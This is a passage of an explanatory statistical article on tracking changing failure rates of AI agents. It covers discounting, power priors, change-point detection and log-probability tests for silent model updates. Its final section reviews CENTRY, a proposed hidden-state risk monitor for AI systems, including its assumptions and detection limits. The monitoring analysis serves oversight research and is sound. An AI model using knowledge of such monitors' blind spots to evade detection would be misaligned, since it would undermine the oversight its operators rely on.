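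A particle filter with fixed parameters can also run out of particles in the range it needs. With a uniform prior, the first 500 tasks leave a probability of about 6 in a billion that the rate is above 8%. A filter that has resampled its particles to match this distribution would almost certainly have none near 10%, even with a million particles. *A sequential Monte Carlo algorithm for data assimilation problems in ecology* (Adjei, Cooke and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure in models of animal populations. If too much new data arrives at once, most particles get tiny weights, and the filter has to generate new ones.

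New particles alone would not be enough here. The Metropolis moves that rejuvenate a dosing filter test each proposed value against all earlier measurements, so they would reject a proposed rate of 10% because of the first 500 tasks. Even with unlimited particles, the filter would give the same wrong answer as the formula. The analyst has to change the model so that the rate can vary over time.

### Giving old observations less weight

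Exponential discounting shrinks the accumulated counts before adding each new result. With y = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the beta parameters become

α_t = λ × α_(t−1) + y_t

β_t = λ × β_(t−1) + 1 − y_t

where λ is between 0 and 1. A result from s tasks ago has a weight of λ^s, and the total weight levels off at 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 tasks when λ is 0.95. The formula also discounts the population prior. To keep the prior at full strength, the analyst can add back (1 − λ) times its original parameters at each step.

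Fifty tasks after the jump, a discount of 0.95 leaves the old data with 0.95^50, or 7.7%, of the weight, so the estimate averages

0.077 × 2% + 0.923 × 10% = 9.4%

This is close to the truth on average, but the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so an individual estimate could easily be 5% or 14%. The next table compares several discounts. The typical error combines the standard error with the average distance from the true 10%. The last column gives the standard error if the rate had stayed at 2%. All figures except the average estimate are in percentage points.

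| Method | Average estimate after the jump | Standard error | Typical error | Standard error without a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 2.7% | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| λ = 0.99 | 5.2% | 1.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| λ = 0.98 | 7.1% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| λ = 0.95 | 9.4% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Restart at the jump | 10.0% | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

Someone who knew when the change happened and discarded everything before it would still have a typical error of 4.2 points, because 50 tasks are too few for a more precise estimate. In this example, a discount of 0.98 does about as well without knowing the date, but only because its 50-task memory happens to match the number of tasks since the jump. Ten tasks after the jump, its estimate would still be close to 2%. A user who chose 0.95 to be safe would have more than three times the necessary error whenever the rate was stable.

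A random-step model instead states how the rate is supposed to move. It adds a small random change before each task:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) + ε_t, where ε_t has mean 0 and variance q

Analysts usually apply this to the log-odds, but small changes are easier to follow on the rate itself. With a normal approximation, the estimate moves toward each new result by a fraction K of the difference:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (y_t − old estimate)

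If ω is the variance of a single result, the uncertainty no longer shrinks to zero as data accumulate but settles at a variance of

(√(q² + 4qω) − q)/2

and K settles at this variance divided by ω. At a failure rate of 2%, ω is 0.0196. A typical step of 0.1 percentage points per task gives a lasting standard deviation of 1.2 points and a K of 0.7%. That is too slow for the jump, since after 50 tasks at the new rate the estimate would average only 4.4%.

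Discounting at 0.95 follows the same rule with K = 5%. A random-step model gives that value only if the typical step is 0.7 points per task, which adds up to about 7 points over 100 tasks. Few people would believe this of a system whose rate had been steady at 2%. Small random steps suit gradual changes, such as growing memory or a shifting mix of users. For sudden changes, a better model keeps the rate constant on most tasks and gives it a small chance of jumping anywhere in the population distribution. In a particle filter, this can be done by replacing perhaps 1% of the particles with new draws from the population prior at each step, so that some are always near any plausible new value.

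A power prior reduces the weight of a whole batch of old data by raising its likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior for the new period ∝ original prior × (likelihood of the old data)^a

For a failure rate, this multiplies the old counts by the power a. With a = 0.1, the 10 failures in 500 tasks count as 1 in 50, and adding the five new failures in 50 tasks gives 6 in 100, or 6%. Setting a to 1 counts the old data in full, and setting it to 0 ignores the old data.

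Power priors suit a known version change, where all data from before one date should be discounted equally. Earlier releases can help set the size of the discount. In OpenAI's published figures, rates of misbehaviour typically changed by a factor of two to two and a half between releases, which corresponds to a prior strength of 2/m tasks, where m is the mean rate. At a mean rate of 2% this is 100 tasks, so the 500 old tasks would get a power of 0.2. The estimate after the jump would then be 7 in 150, or 4.7%, which is still much too low because a fivefold increase is unusual in that record. Ordinary failures may also vary less between releases than rare misbehaviour.

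### Detecting that something changed

Change-point detection looks for the moment when old data stopped being relevant. A common method, the cumulative sum, keeps a running score:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(p₁(y_t)/p₀(y_t)))

Here p₀ is the probability of the latest result at the old failure rate, and p₁ is its probability at a suspected new rate. With rates of 2% and 10%, a failure adds 1.61 to the score and a success subtracts 0.085. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the analyst restarts the estimate. At a true failure rate of 10%, the score rises by an average of 0.084 per task, so it takes about 50 tasks to reach a threshold of 4.

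A lower threshold detects changes sooner but produces more false alarms. The trade-off is easiest to calculate for separate blocks of 50 tasks. With a threshold of five failures per block, only 0.3% of blocks at the old rate of 2% would give a false alarm, but there is a 43% chance of missing the jump in the first block after it. Lowering the threshold to three reduces that chance to 11% but raises the false alarm rate to 8%.

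Detecting a change in a failure rate doesn't establish the new rate. Five failures in 50 tasks are 68 times as probable at a rate of 10% as at 2%, which is good evidence that a rate previously at 2% has risen. But they are also 24 times as probable at 5% as at 2%, and 11 times as probable at 20% as at 2%. They are only 2.8 times as probable at 10% as at 5%, so the 50 tasks leave open whether the rate has risen to 5% or to as much as 20%.

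With fewer tasks, even the first question depends on the prior. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a change = prior odds × (probability of the data at the new rate)/(probability at the old rate)

Two failures in the first 20 tasks are 5.4 times as probable if the failure rate is 10% as if it is 2%. If the prior probability of a change from 2% to 10% just before these tasks was 1%, the updated probability is 5% and the expected failure rate is 2.4%. If the prior probability was 10%, the updated probability is 38% and the expected rate is 5.0%. These calculations assume that the analyst knows when the change would have happened and what the new rate would be. If the analyst also has to infer those from the same 20 results, the conclusion is weaker.

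Evidence that doesn't depend on failures can help with the date. Chauvin and colleagues' test uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next pieces of text. The tester repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and records these values for the first piece of the reply. They vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares their averages between two periods:

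S = average over all observed pieces of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

It then shuffles the samples between the periods many times to see how often an S at least as large arises by chance. In experiments on 290 altered versions of small models, this test detected changes as small as a single training step on one example. Hourly testing would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two less accurate alternatives. However, only 23% of the services the team could reach on a large marketplace supply log probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) works without them by applying a statistical test to text the model produces at different times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also covers users who see only the answers, and tries to limit how many queries they need.

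Such a test can respond to a change of graphics chip that makes no difference to the customer, so after an alarm it is better to raise the prior probability of a change than to discard all the old results. In the example with two failures in 20 tasks, raising this prior from 1% to 50% would increase the expected failure rate from 2.4% to 8.7%. The test also can't detect growth in an agent's memory or a change in users, because neither affects how the model responds to the letter "x".

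The provider can estimate the new failure rate far more quickly than any single customer can, because an update affects all customers at once. With 40 customers and 50 graded tasks from each, it has 2,000 results soon after the update. If the overall rate has risen from 2% to 10%, the estimated shift in log-odds is 1.7, with a standard error of about 0.07. The provider can apply this shift to every customer, as a hospital does when it shifts the intercept of a risk score. A customer whose old rate was 1% would get a forecast of 5.2% before its first failure. This assumes that the update multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, which may be wrong if it affected only some kinds of task.

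### CENTRY: risk as a hidden state

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that treats the risk of an AI system as a hidden state that changes over time. The monitor sees only the system's inputs and actions. Its hidden state has four parts. One changes quickly and describes the current interaction, while the other three change slowly and represent risks from the system's data, its hardware and its model. Each part has a normal distribution, and for every interaction the monitor goes through these steps:

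1. Predict the next interaction.
2. Measure the surprise, which is the log loss of that prediction.
3. Update the distributions of all four parts.
4. Convert each of the three slow parts into a risk rating between 0 and 1, compare it with a limit, and choose an intervention if necessary. This could be blocking a data source or switching to a safer model.
5. Adjust the monitor's own parameters, and carry the updated distributions forward as the prior for the next interaction.

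The last step is a general form of the random-step model. If z is one part of the hidden state, y the latest interaction and c the intervention, then

next prior(z′) = ∫ p(z′ | z, y, c) × posterior(z) dz

In the simplest case, z′ equals a × z + b plus random noise with variance q. If z is normally distributed with mean μ and variance Σ, then z′ is normally distributed with mean aμ + b and variance a²Σ + q. Because the formula includes the intervention c, the monitor can in principle attribute a fall in failures to its own action rather than to a safer system, which isn't possible with simple discounting.

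The starting priors are much less developed. Banerjee and Raju list properties that should influence them, such as the source of the training data, the available computing power and how well engineers can interpret the model. But they give no rule for turning these into a mean and a variance, and acknowledge that constructing good priors is an open problem. In the cases with customers, hospitals and patients, the prior strength was estimated from differences between earlier contexts. Estimating it for CENTRY would require comparable records from many monitored systems.

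Their worked example concerns an assistant that gives doctors information about medicines. It confidently replies that two drugs need no special monitoring, without citing a source. The monitor had given this kind of answer a probability of 4%, so the surprise is −log(0.04), or 3.2, above the chosen threshold of 2.5. The hidden state for data risk has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The rating is the probability that this state is above zero, which is 97.7%, so the monitor blocks an unreliable source and requires two approved ones to agree. The assumed effect of this action is

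z′ = 0.3 × z − 0.55 + noise with a standard deviation of 0.18

This gives a new mean of −0.40, a standard deviation of 0.195 and a rating of 2%.

The rating falls from 97.7% to 2% before the assistant has answered another question. The whole fall comes from the assumed effect of the intervention, and Banerjee and Raju say all the numbers are illustrative. The rating is not a probability of harm, and someone would have to compare ratings with recorded harm in many systems to interpret it as one.

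CENTRY's 28 theorems rely on strong assumptions. For example, the one on detection delay bounds the average time the monitor needs to detect a lasting jump in risk, but it assumes that the monitor is given the new value of b at the moment of the jump, and so both the timing of the change and the level the risk is heading toward. If the monitor instead kept the old b, with a = 0.9 and an update that moves its prediction 10% of the way toward each new measurement, its estimate would settle only 53% of the way from the old level to the new one, because every prediction pulls it back toward the old level. The learning step might eventually correct b, but the theorem doesn't cover how long that would take.

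If a shift is as large as the noise in a single observation, the formula gives about 40 independent observations as the number needed to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two components caused it. For a shift half that size, the number is about 160. Banerjee and Raju note that successive interactions are often dependent, so the real number would be higher. They also say that behaviour alone may not identify the cause of a risk. A confident answer that cites no source could result from poor data or from a new model, and more answers of the same kind would not show which.

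Banerjee and Raju have not tested CENTRY on a deployed system or a benchmark, so there is no evidence yet that it predicts failures. They have a sensible plan to test its predictions on interactions the monitor has not seen, then degrade one component at a time to check whether the matching rating changes and the others stay steady. A comparison with a discounted failure count on the same deployment would be an important addition, because the count has one parameter to choose, while CENTRY requires training several neural networks on the same data.
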